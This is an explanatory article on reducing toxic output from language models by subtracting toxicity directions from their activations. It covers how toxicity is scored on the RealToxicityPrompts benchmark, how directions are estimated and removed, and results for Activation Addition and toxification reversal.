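# Detoxifying language model output by subtracting toxicity vectors

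## Toxic text from language models and how it is measured

Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to produce insults, threats, slurs and similar text, while changing its other behavior as little as possible. One group of methods changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and subtract it while the model generates text. The weights set during training stay the same.

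Toxic output is most obvious in base models, which developers have trained only to continue text and have not yet tuned to follow instructions. Most of their training text comes from the web, and some of it is abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were toxic. A base model may therefore finish even a harmless opening with an insult. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I expected him to carry on in the article saying that I was", where the harmless "smart" and the mildly toxic "stupid" are both grammatical next words.

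Most studies in this literature take their definition of "toxic" from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive others out of the conversation. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw calibrated to be read as the probability that the text is toxic. A text scoring 0.5 or above counts as toxic because it is at least as likely to be toxic as not. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. Among its other faults, Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English, which a later section discusses. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so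 future studies will need a different scorer.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, substantially reduces toxicity but doesn't eliminate it. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report that with harmless prompts, the toxicity rate was 20.3% for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for the tuned version. With toxic prompts, the rates were 98.8% and 62.8%. They describe the measure loosely, as an average score converted to a percentage, so the drop between the two versions is more informative than any single rate.

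In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) sent 1,200 toxic prompts to five instruction-tuned models, with a neutral system prompt and a request for about 150 words. The share of replies with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more ranged from 3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 28% for Qwen2.5 7B. Further training to make such models reason step by step often undid part of the instruction tuning. The share rose from 21% to 45% in one reasoning version of Qwen2.5 14B, but fell from 28% to 8% in a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 7B. The models were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

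Toxic replies are even harder to avoid when prompts are about minority groups. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four instruction-tuned models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice without obvious slurs. Between 34% and 40% of the replies were toxic.

Even so, most work on toxicity vectors tests base models. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) attribute this to the models' lack of safety training, which makes them produce toxic text more readily in response to provoking prompts and gives a detoxification method more to remove.

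### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and where a toxicity vector can act depends on how a transformer computes its next word. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs one forward pass through the network for each token it writes. The example here is GPT-2 Large, the 774-million-parameter model used in most of the older experiments.

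A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. The model looks up a vector of 1,280 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries through the network. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and every layer changes the stream by addition:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward part. The equations in this section omit layer normalization, a rescaling step. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a vector subtracted at layer 10 is still missing at layer 30 unless the layers in between add it back.

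Attention heads are the parts that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 Large has 20 of them in each layer, working side by side. When the pass reaches the final "was" of the example prompt, a head assigns a weight to every token up to and including that one, and the weights sum to 1. It also multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W_V$, which leaves a shorter vector of 64 numbers. Then it adds these short vectors together in proportion to the weights:

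$$v_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V^{l,h}$$

In this formula $A_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when it computes its output for token $i$. The result, $v_i^{l,h}$, is the head's value vector for token $i$. Many textbooks use that name for the short vectors before the weighted sum, but Leong and colleagues apply it to the sum, and so does everything below. An output matrix $W_O$ brings each head's value vector back to 1,280 numbers, and the layer adds up the heads:

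$$a_i^{l} = \sum_{h} v_i^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

The feed-forward part comes next. For each token separately, it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 1,280 numbers and adds it to the stream.

After the last layer the model compares the final token's residual stream with every entry in its vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Each comparison produces one raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

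$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The difference between two tokens' logits determines their relative probability. If "smart" has a logit of 2 and "stupid" a logit of 1, "smart" is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts the next pass. Most studies use nucleus sampling, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

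Because continuations are sampled at random, the same prompt can produce harmless text on one run and toxic text on the next, so a single continuation per prompt gives little evidence of what a model may do. Gehman and colleagues tried one harmless prompt that ends with "she's full". GPT-2's least toxic continuation was about water and scored 0.019, while its most toxic one completed the phrase with an expletive and scored 0.925.

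### The RealToxicityPrompts test

The usual test uses the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used Perspective to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range, split each sentence in the middle and kept the first part as the prompt. After filtering, 99,016 prompts remained, averaging about 12 tokens. Papers report results separately for the 21,744 toxic prompts, which score 0.5 or more on their own, and the 77,272 non-toxic ones.

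Because the sentences were sampled evenly across the toxicity scale, half of them scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts did. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the openings of sentences that were toxic overall. The dataset is therefore useful for stress-testing a model, but it is a poor guide to how often the model produces toxic text in ordinary use.

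In the standard procedure the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the scorer rates every one. Two summary numbers follow. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among a prompt's continuations and averages it over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. With two invented prompts and three continuations each, the arithmetic looks like this:

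| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Highest score | At least one at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Prompt B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. Toxicity probability is 1 out of 2, or 50%, although only one continuation in six is toxic. If a detoxification method lowers the 0.70 to 0.49 and changes nothing else, expected maximum toxicity falls to 0.445 and toxicity probability falls to zero. Toxicity probability can exaggerate a small shift near the threshold, so papers usually report both.

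On the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% for the smallest GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Toxic prompts raised these figures to 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored almost the same on non-toxic prompts (0.52 and 50%), so greater size alone did not reduce toxicity.

The 48% is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws, so the share of individual continuations that are toxic is much lower. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 independent draws would include at least one toxic continuation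 for about 66% of prompts ($1 - 0.958^{25}$). The lower observed figure suggests that some prompts lead to toxic text repeatedly and others hardly ever, though Jigsaw changed the scorer in the years between the two measurements. Gehman and colleagues observed this clustering directly when they found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from each of the five models they tested, which they labelled a "challenging" subset.

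Any score has to be reported with the number of continuations per prompt, since the highest score among 25 continuations will tend to exceed the highest among five. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a page in a Stanford collection of benchmark results, lists scores from five continuations per prompt and notes that they are not directly comparable with the original metrics. Recent steering papers vary the setup further. *GAPS* (2026), for example, uses 500 toxic prompts with ten continuations each, on instruction-tuned models.

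### Fluency and variety

A model that produced only blank lines would have a perfect toxicity score, so studies also check whether the text is still any good. The standard measure is perplexity. A second language model, usually a larger one from the same family, reads the continuation and assigns a probability to each of its $n$ tokens given the tokens before it. Perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\right)$$

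where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for everything before it. If the scoring model gives every token a probability of one tenth, perplexity is 10. Researchers read lower values as more fluent. That reading fails for repetitive text, because a phrase that has already appeared five times is very easy to predict the sixth time.

Distinct-n detects repetition by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in a text by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat and the cat" has three different words out of five, so its distinct-1 is 0.6, and three different pairs out of four, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. For unmodified GPT-2 Large, *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a distinct-1 of 0.588 and a distinct-2 of 0.856. A method that greatly lowers these values has probably made the model repeat itself. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) still uses the measure, reporting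 distinct-4 alongside perplexity.

Some papers instead measure the altered model's own perplexity on text that people wrote, often Wikipedia articles. A rise means that the intervention has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language. *GAPS* uses this measure and also tests the model's knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects.

None of these numbers travels well from one paper to another. Three studies measured GPT-2 Large before any detoxification, so the model was identical each time:

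| Study | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Toxicity scorer | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | 7,785 non-toxic | 25 | Their own classifier | 0.457 | 38.2% | 11.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Random sample | 25 | Perspective | 0.557 | 56.7% | 27.3 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,199 challenging | 3 | Perspective | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |

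Much of the spread in perplexity probably comes from sampling. Saglam and Kalogerias set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.1. At that setting the model nearly always picks its most probable token, and highly probable text has low perplexity by definition. A detoxified model with a toxicity probability of 20% could thus be a modest success in one paper and a large one in another. It is safer to compare a detoxified model with the unmodified model in the same experiment than with models in other papers.

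### Earlier remedies

Before activation steering, there were three kinds of methods for reducing toxic output. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on cleaner text or human preferences. Decoding-time control leaves the weights unchanged and lowers the probability of risky tokens just before sampling, usually using a second model that recognizes toxic text. Prompting adds words to the input, such as a line describing the text to come as polite, and works only if the model continues in that style.

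Banning bad words, the crudest form of decoding-time control, reduces toxicity only slightly. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 43%. A model can insult or threaten people with ordinary words, and the sentence may already be heading that way by the time the model computes the logits. Steering acts earlier in the forward pass, on the value vectors of the attention heads or on the residual stream.

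## How a toxicity direction is found and removed

Subtracting a vector can reduce toxicity only if toxicity corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the model's activations. This assumption is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions, and that a concept is more strongly present the further an activation vector extends along its direction. One vector can extend along many directions at once, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to setting thousands of sliders, one for each direction.

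The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Such regularities are inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. It also lists findings that contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, in which some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a concept that fails the test may be one of those that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to test one concept at a time and specify the model, layer and dataset. Finding a toxicity direction in GPT-2, for example, does not guarantee that Llama has one.

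The survey also distinguishes between two claims that papers often confuse: that a classifier can detect toxicity from a model's activations, and that the model uses that information to pick the next word. The first can be true without the second. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes.

### The toxic subspace study of 2021

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, looked for toxicity in sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. The embeddings came from BERT, a model designed to analyze text rather than continue it. They started with toxic sentences such as "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think". A classifier blanked out words one at a time, starting with the one that contributed most to the toxicity, until the estimated probability of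 toxicity fell below 0.25. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the embedding of the blanked sentence from that of the original. Because the two sentences were otherwise identical, their topic and shared wording should largely cancel out.

Wang and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to thousands of these differences. In the Wikipedia comments, one direction captured far more variation than the others, with a singular value of 64.8 compared with 21.0 for the next. The researchers kept seven directions, which together span the "toxic subspace", and removed each embedding's components along them.

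Before the seven directions were removed, a classifier flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments. Afterwards it flagged 14. With the same directions removed, the classifiers flagged 3 of 1,000 toxic items from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, down from 834, and 37 of 1,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, down from 890. Directions fitted on RealToxicityPrompts transferred less well and left 170 Wikipedia comments flagged.

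These numbers probably overstate how cleanly the subspace isolates toxicity. The classifiers were trained on unmodified embeddings, so a large enough shift can change their predictions even if the toxicity remains. For example, removing only the fifth candidate direction made the classifier label 1,978 of 2,000 comments toxic, about twice as many as before. Removing all seven directions also changed the embeddings considerably. Their average cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell to between roughly 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 0.94 or higher after blanking out the toxic words. Wang and colleagues deliberately generated no text, so their results don't show whether removing these directions makes a model's output less toxic.

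Steering experiments test the second claim. Lee and colleagues count the detoxification results of Activation Addition, a 2023 method described below, as evidence that toxicity has a linear representation. They note that steering sentiment and toxicity works best in the middle layers, whereas the mathematical arguments for expecting linear directions cover only the last layer. The reason for this mismatch is still an open question.

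### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference of means. Researchers run toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{tox}} - \mu_{\text{non}}$$

Illia Makarov, in *One Vector or Many?*, used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw collection of Wikipedia discussions. The non-toxic comments had to be free of all six labels in the dataset, so that a comment marked only as obscene or insulting could not end up on the harmless side. (Makarov subtracts the means in the opposite order and adds the result, which comes to the same thing.)

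A comment has many tokens, so the researcher must also choose whether to average the mean vector of each text, the vectors of its individual tokens or only the vector of its last token. Some tokens can badly distort the estimate. In Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model, the vector for a text's first token had a median length of 4,146 at layer 20, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. A vector that long contributes about 415 to the average of a ten-token comment but only 41 to that of a hundred-token comment. If it is much the same in every text and the toxic comments are shorter, the difference of means would mostly measure text length. Makarov dropped the first token because it would otherwise have dominated the estimate for Granite.

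Topic is harder to exclude, because the difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the insults in a dataset appear mainly in political arguments, the vector will contain some politics. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) sorted the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone could distinguish toxic from non-toxic prompts 71.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network that read the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.8%, so more than half of its advantage over guessing could come from topic.

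The vector captures style in the same way. Makarov grouped the tokens of toxic comments and found that the groups furthest from their non-toxic counterparts contained profanity, slurs and junk strings. A vector fitted on such comments may be better at removing swearing than polite contempt.

A linear probe uses the same labelled activations but learns to classify them. It computes

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

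where $x$ is an activation vector, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The dot product $w \cdot x$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. After training, $w$ serves as the toxicity direction. Other concepts work the same way: *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe that detects whether a model's output is in French, whose weights researchers read as the direction for English versus French.

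The probe and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Suppose the difference of means is (2, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. If both groups are bell-shaped and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (0.5, 1). It gives the second coordinate more weight, even though the gap there is smaller, because that coordinate varies less within each group.

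A probe will therefore pick up anything that reliably predicts the label. If many toxic comments in the training data mention a particular minority, the group's name helps classify them and affects $w$. Wang and colleagues faced the same risk with the classifier that chose which words to blank out, so they used one whose training data balanced toxic and non-toxic mentions of such groups. Steering is also complicated by the length of $w$, which depends on how the probe was trained. Subtracting $w$ once may move a toxic activation far too little or far too much.

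The third estimate needs no labelled texts. It compares the activations $h$ that two contrasting prompts produce at the same layer:

$$d = h(p_{\text{tox}}) - h(p_{\text{non}})$$

If one prompt is shorter, padding brings it to the same number of tokens, so that every token has a counterpart. With only one pair, there is no averaging, and every difference in wording goes into the vector. For example, "Hate" minus "Love" gives a direction for sentiment, which is much broader than toxicity. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a pure topic vector by contrasting the word "weddings" with a blank space. Adding this vector at the best layer made over 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations mention weddings, up from about 2%. A vector built from two prompts that differed in both hostility and subject would therefore steer both. Leong and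 colleagues use longer prompts and compute a new contrast for each token.

### Removing the direction

Once there is a direction $d$, it can be removed from an activation $x$ in at least three ways:

$$\text{Fixed subtraction:} \quad x' = x - \alpha d$$

$$\text{Projection:} \quad x' = x - \frac{x \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

$$\text{Recentring:} \quad x' = x - \frac{(x - \mu_{\text{non}}) \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

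Fixed subtraction, projection and recentring all subtract a multiple of the toxicity direction $d$ from an activation $x$. Fixed subtraction uses the same multiple, the steering strength $\alpha$, for every activation. Projection subtracts the whole component of $x$ along $d$, leaving zero. Wang and colleagues did this with seven directions at once. Recentring sets the component to its average value in non-toxic text.

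The three methods give different results in an example with two numbers per activation. If the toxic mean is (3, 1) and the non-toxic mean is (1, 0), then $d$ = (2, 1) and $d \cdot d$ = 5. The activation (3, 0) has a dot product of 6 with $d$, so its component along $d$ is $(6/5)d$, or $1.2d$. Fixed subtraction with $\alpha$ = 1 removes $d$ and gives (1, −1). Projection removes the whole component, $1.2d$ = (2.4, 1.2), and gives (0.6, −1.2). The non-toxic mean has a component of $0.4d$, so recentring removes only the excess, $0.8d$ = (1.6, 0.8), and gives (1.4, −0.8).

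Now take a harmless activation that lies exactly at the non-toxic mean, (1, 0):

| Removal | (3, 0) becomes | Copies of $d$ removed | Harmless (1, 0) becomes | Copies of $d$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction, $\alpha$ = 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Projection | (0.6, −1.2) | 1.2 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.4 |
| Recentring | (1.4, −0.8) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Fixed subtraction with $\alpha$ = 1 moves the toxic mean exactly onto the non-toxic mean, so it is the right correction for an average toxic activation. But it subtracts the same vector from every activation, toxic or not, so the harmless activation's component along $d$ drops from 0.4 copies to −0.6. That puts it as far below the non-toxic mean as the toxic mean is above it, and the later layers have to predict the next word from an activation that ordinary text may rarely produce.

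Makarov measured this damage on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Adding three times the non-toxic-minus-toxic difference raised median perplexity by 23% in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and by 28% in Granite. Some later methods vary the adjustment from token to token or apply it only where the text appears toxic.

Projection moves the harmless activation less in this example, but only because the non-toxic mean has a small component along $d$. If every activation were shifted by (10, 5), fixed subtraction and recentring would move the harmless activation by the same amounts as before, while projection would remove 5.4 copies of $d$ from it. Projection sets the component along $d$ to zero, which is an arbitrary target unless non-toxic activations have components near zero.

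Projection has an advantage if the aim is to hide toxicity from a linear probe. In the example, it moves both means to (0.2, −0.4), so a new probe has no difference of means to detect. However, linear erasure can leave a concept in the activations, and Simai and colleagues note that nonlinear classifiers can then recover it.

Recentring leaves (1, 0) unchanged because that activation is exactly at the non-toxic average. It would move a harmless activation at (0, 0), whose component is below average, to (0.8, 0.4), toward the toxic side. Recentring also depends on a mean from the fitting data, which may not suit new text. Wang and colleagues rejected a related correction for this reason. Both recentring and projection give every activation the same component along $d$, so if the direction also carries topic, they erase topic differences along it. Fixed subtraction moves all activations equally,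 so it preserves the differences between them.

### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in 2023 as a general method for steering a model with a pair of prompts. For sentiment, the prompts can be as short as "Love" and "Hate". The method runs each prompt through the model, records the residual stream just before a chosen layer and subtracts the second set of vectors from the first. It multiplies the result by a steering strength and adds it to the residual stream at the first tokens of the user's prompt, at the same layer. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" is the same as subtracting "Hate" minus "Love". In one example, the model continued a prompt that began "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered and a declaration of love when steered.

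The method requires no training, but the user has to find a suitable layer and strength by trial. Its effect on toxicity was modest. Early tests used OPT 6.7B and Llama 3 8B, two base models from Meta. A later version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, prepared for the ICLR 2025 conference, reported further tests using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a strength of 3, and added prompts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The table gives the Perspective toxicity score for the continuations, not the expected maximum toxicity.

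| Model | Prompts | Toxicity | Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.134 → 0.112 | −16% | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.114 → 0.108 | −5% | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Llama 8B, later version | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.127 → 0.101 | −20% | 16.0 → 20.4 |
| Llama 8B, later version | /pol/ | 0.323 → 0.305 | −6% | 19.3 → 48.0 |

Turner and colleagues first presented the OPT result as the state of the art, since the best competing method they listed scored 0.122. They withdrew the claim in the later version after a comparison with stronger methods. The best of these scored 0.090 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.205 on /pol/, with almost no loss of fluency. On /pol/, Activation Addition reduced toxicity by 6% but more than doubled perplexity. In a separate test of general knowledge, the model's answers hardly changed, but the test covered only questions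 unrelated to the steering vector.

Simai and colleagues later obtained much larger reductions with a version of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. They intervened at the final layer and at every generation step, and used a different toxicity scorer. At a strength of 1, toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.076 and perplexity rose from 3.44 to 4.03. At a strength of 2, toxicity was 0.029 and perplexity 6.60. The similarity score between continuations and their prompts also fell, from 0.387 without steering to 0.335 at a strength of 1 and 0.264 at a strength of 2. This would be expected if the vector carried topic as well as toxicity, though general damage to the text could also cause it.

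## Reversing the effect of a toxic prompt inside attention heads

Toxification reversal, which like Activation Addition dates from 2023, computes a new vector for every attention head each time the model generates a token, using the text that the model is continuing, whereas Activation Addition computes its vector once from two prompts unrelated to the user's text. Leong and colleagues add a prefix that introduces the text as toxic, record how the prefix changes the heads' value vectors, and shift the value vectors of the text without the prefix in the opposite direction. They tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which was already four years old. Later papers use the method mainly as a baseline.

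### Self-debiasing

The idea of turning a toxic prefix against itself comes from self-debiasing, a decoding-time method from 2021 that needs no training data or word list. At every step it computes the next-token probabilities twice, once for the plain text and once with a prefix that describes the unwanted behavior. If the prefix makes a token more probable, the method multiplies the token's plain probability by

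$$e^{-\lambda\,(p_{\text{prefix}} - p_{\text{plain}})}$$

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the prefix raises "stupid" from 0.02 to 0.07. With $\lambda$ = 10 the method multiplies the plain probability of "stupid" by 0.61, and with $\lambda$ = 50 by 0.08.

This correction comes at the end of the forward pass. Leong and colleagues kept the toxic prefix but moved the correction into the attention heads, which are the only way the prefix's content can reach the current token.

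### The two passes

Take the earlier prompt that ends "saying that I was". The first pass runs the model on two versions of it side by side. One begins "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:" and the other "The following text is kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive:". For head $h$ in layer $l$, the method takes the value vector of the last token, "was", from each version and subtracts:

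$$\Delta v^{l,h} = v_{\text{toxic}}^{l,h} - v_{\text{polite}}^{l,h}$$

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads, so this produces 720 toxicity directions of 64 numbers each. These directions are valid for only one token. After the model generates that token, the method appends it to both versions and computes all 720 directions again.

The second pass runs the model on the prompt alone, and here the method changes the value vector $v^{l,h}$ of the last token at every head. It leaves the earlier tokens unchanged because altering them could make the continuation drift away from the prompt. Two factors determine how much of the difference it subtracts:

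$$\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta v^{l,h} \rVert$$

$$\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 1 + \max\left(0,\ \cos(v^{l,h},\, p^{l,h})\right)$$

$$\tilde v^{l,h} = v^{l,h} - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{\alpha}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{\beta}\,\Delta v^{l,h}$$

The norm factor grows with the length of the difference. Leong and colleagues reasoned that if the toxic prefix changes a head's output a lot, that head probably contributes a lot to toxic text. The similarity factor compares the current value vector with $p^{l,h}$, the head's value vector at the last token of the toxic prefix. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, $p^{l,h}$ depends on the prefix alone and is the same for every prompt. A negative cosine counts as zero, so the similarity factor can strengthen the subtraction but never weaken it.

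The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the two factors count, and Leong and colleagues set them to 0.4 and 0.6. The steering strength is the product of the two powers. It varies by head and token and is never less than 1. With these settings, the similarity factor can raise it by at most 52% ($2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$), while the norm factor has no upper limit.

The last step restores the layer's original scale. It joins the 20 value vectors of a layer into one vector of 1,280 numbers, $\tilde v^{l}$, and stretches or shrinks it to the length it had before the subtraction:

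$$v_{\text{new}}^{l} = \tilde v^{l}\,\frac{\lVert v^{l} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde v^{l} \rVert}$$

This keeps the input to the output matrix $W_O$ at its normal size. The rest of the forward pass runs as usual.

### An example with one head

Suppose a layer has one head, and its value vectors have two numbers each. The difference between the toxic and polite versions is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The plain prompt's value vector is (2, 1), and its cosine similarity with the vector from the end of the toxic prefix is 0.5.

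The norm factor is 1 + 1 = 2, and $2^{0.4}$ is about 1.32. The similarity factor is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and $1.5^{0.6}$ is about 1.28. Multiplied together they give a steering strength of about 1.68, so the method subtracts about (1.01, 1.35):

$$(2,\ 1) - 1.68 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) \approx (0.99,\ -0.35)$$

The original vector had length 2.24 and the new one has length 1.05. Rescaling multiplies it by about 2.13 and gives (2.11, −0.74).

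Rescaling undoes part of the subtraction. The subtraction reduced the component along the toxicity direction from 2.00 to 0.32, and the rescaling raised it to 0.68. The rescaling also increased the perpendicular component, which the subtraction had not changed, from 1.00 to 2.13. In a real layer, all 20 heads share one rescaling factor, so even a head that the method barely changed grows or shrinks with the others.

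### Results on GPT-2 Large

Leong and colleagues tested the method on 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. Scoring one method's output with Perspective would have taken almost three hours at its usual limit of about 25 queries a second, so they trained their own classifier to reproduce Perspective's scores. The classifier agreed with Perspective on whether a text was toxic in 94.9% of held-out cases.

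| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 38.2% | 11.29 | 84.2% | 11.85 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda$ = 10 | 32.3% | 13.20 | 80.6% | 14.21 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda$ = 50 | 23.1% | 18.08 | 69.8% | 19.86 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda$ = 100 | 20.3% | 21.09 | 65.5% | 23.32 |
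| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.14 | 62.5% | 13.77 |

Toxification reversal cut the toxicity probability by more than half on non-toxic prompts, but by only about a quarter on toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity fell less steeply, from 0.457 to 0.329 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.759 to 0.607 on toxic ones. Perplexity rose by 16% for both types of prompt. Self-debiasing at its strongest setting reduced toxicity almost as much, but raised perplexity by roughly 90% or more. Both methods used the same toxic prefix, so the difference in results probably comes from where they apply the correction.

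Leong and colleagues also tried letting GPT-2 write freely and having a second model rewrite its output politely. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered toxicity probability only to 34.1% and raised perplexity to 32.87, which they attributed to rewritten text that no longer fit the prompt.

The polite prefix helps preserve fluency. Without it, the method has to compare the toxic version with the plain prompt, and the difference then includes everything that any prefix would change. At the same settings, this version reached a toxicity probability of 15.2% on non-toxic prompts, with a perplexity of 15.76. With the polite prefix and stronger settings ($\alpha$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 1.0), toxicity probability was nearly the same, at 15.8%, but perplexity was clearly lower, at 13.74.

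The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mattered much less. Across the 32 combinations Leong and colleagues tried, expected maximum toxicity stayed between roughly 0.305 and 0.33. The steering strength is at least 1 whatever the exponents, so most of the effect probably comes from the plain subtraction. Leaving out the rescaling step, however, raised perplexity noticeably.

### Human evaluation

Three graduate students then judged 150 samples, 50 comparing toxification reversal with each of three other methods: self-debiasing, DAPT (GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic web text) and DExperts (which uses two extra models to adjust the token probabilities). For each sample, they chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more coherent, or declared a tie. The table gives the shares of wins, ties and losses for toxification reversal.

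| Compared with | Less toxic | More fluent | More coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | 25.6 / 64.3 / 10.1% | 38.8 / 46.5 / 14.7% | 52.7 / 28.7 / 18.6% |
| DAPT | 26.8 / 63.4 / 9.8% | 17.1 / 65.0 / 17.9% | 26.0 / 51.2 / 22.8% |
| DExperts | 18.8 / 71.8 / 9.4% | 23.1 / 62.4 / 14.5% | 26.5 / 55.6 / 17.9% |

The clearest result is that the method produced more coherent text than self-debiasing. Most toxicity comparisons ended in a tie, and the method's lead over DExperts contradicts the automatic scores, in which DExperts did better.

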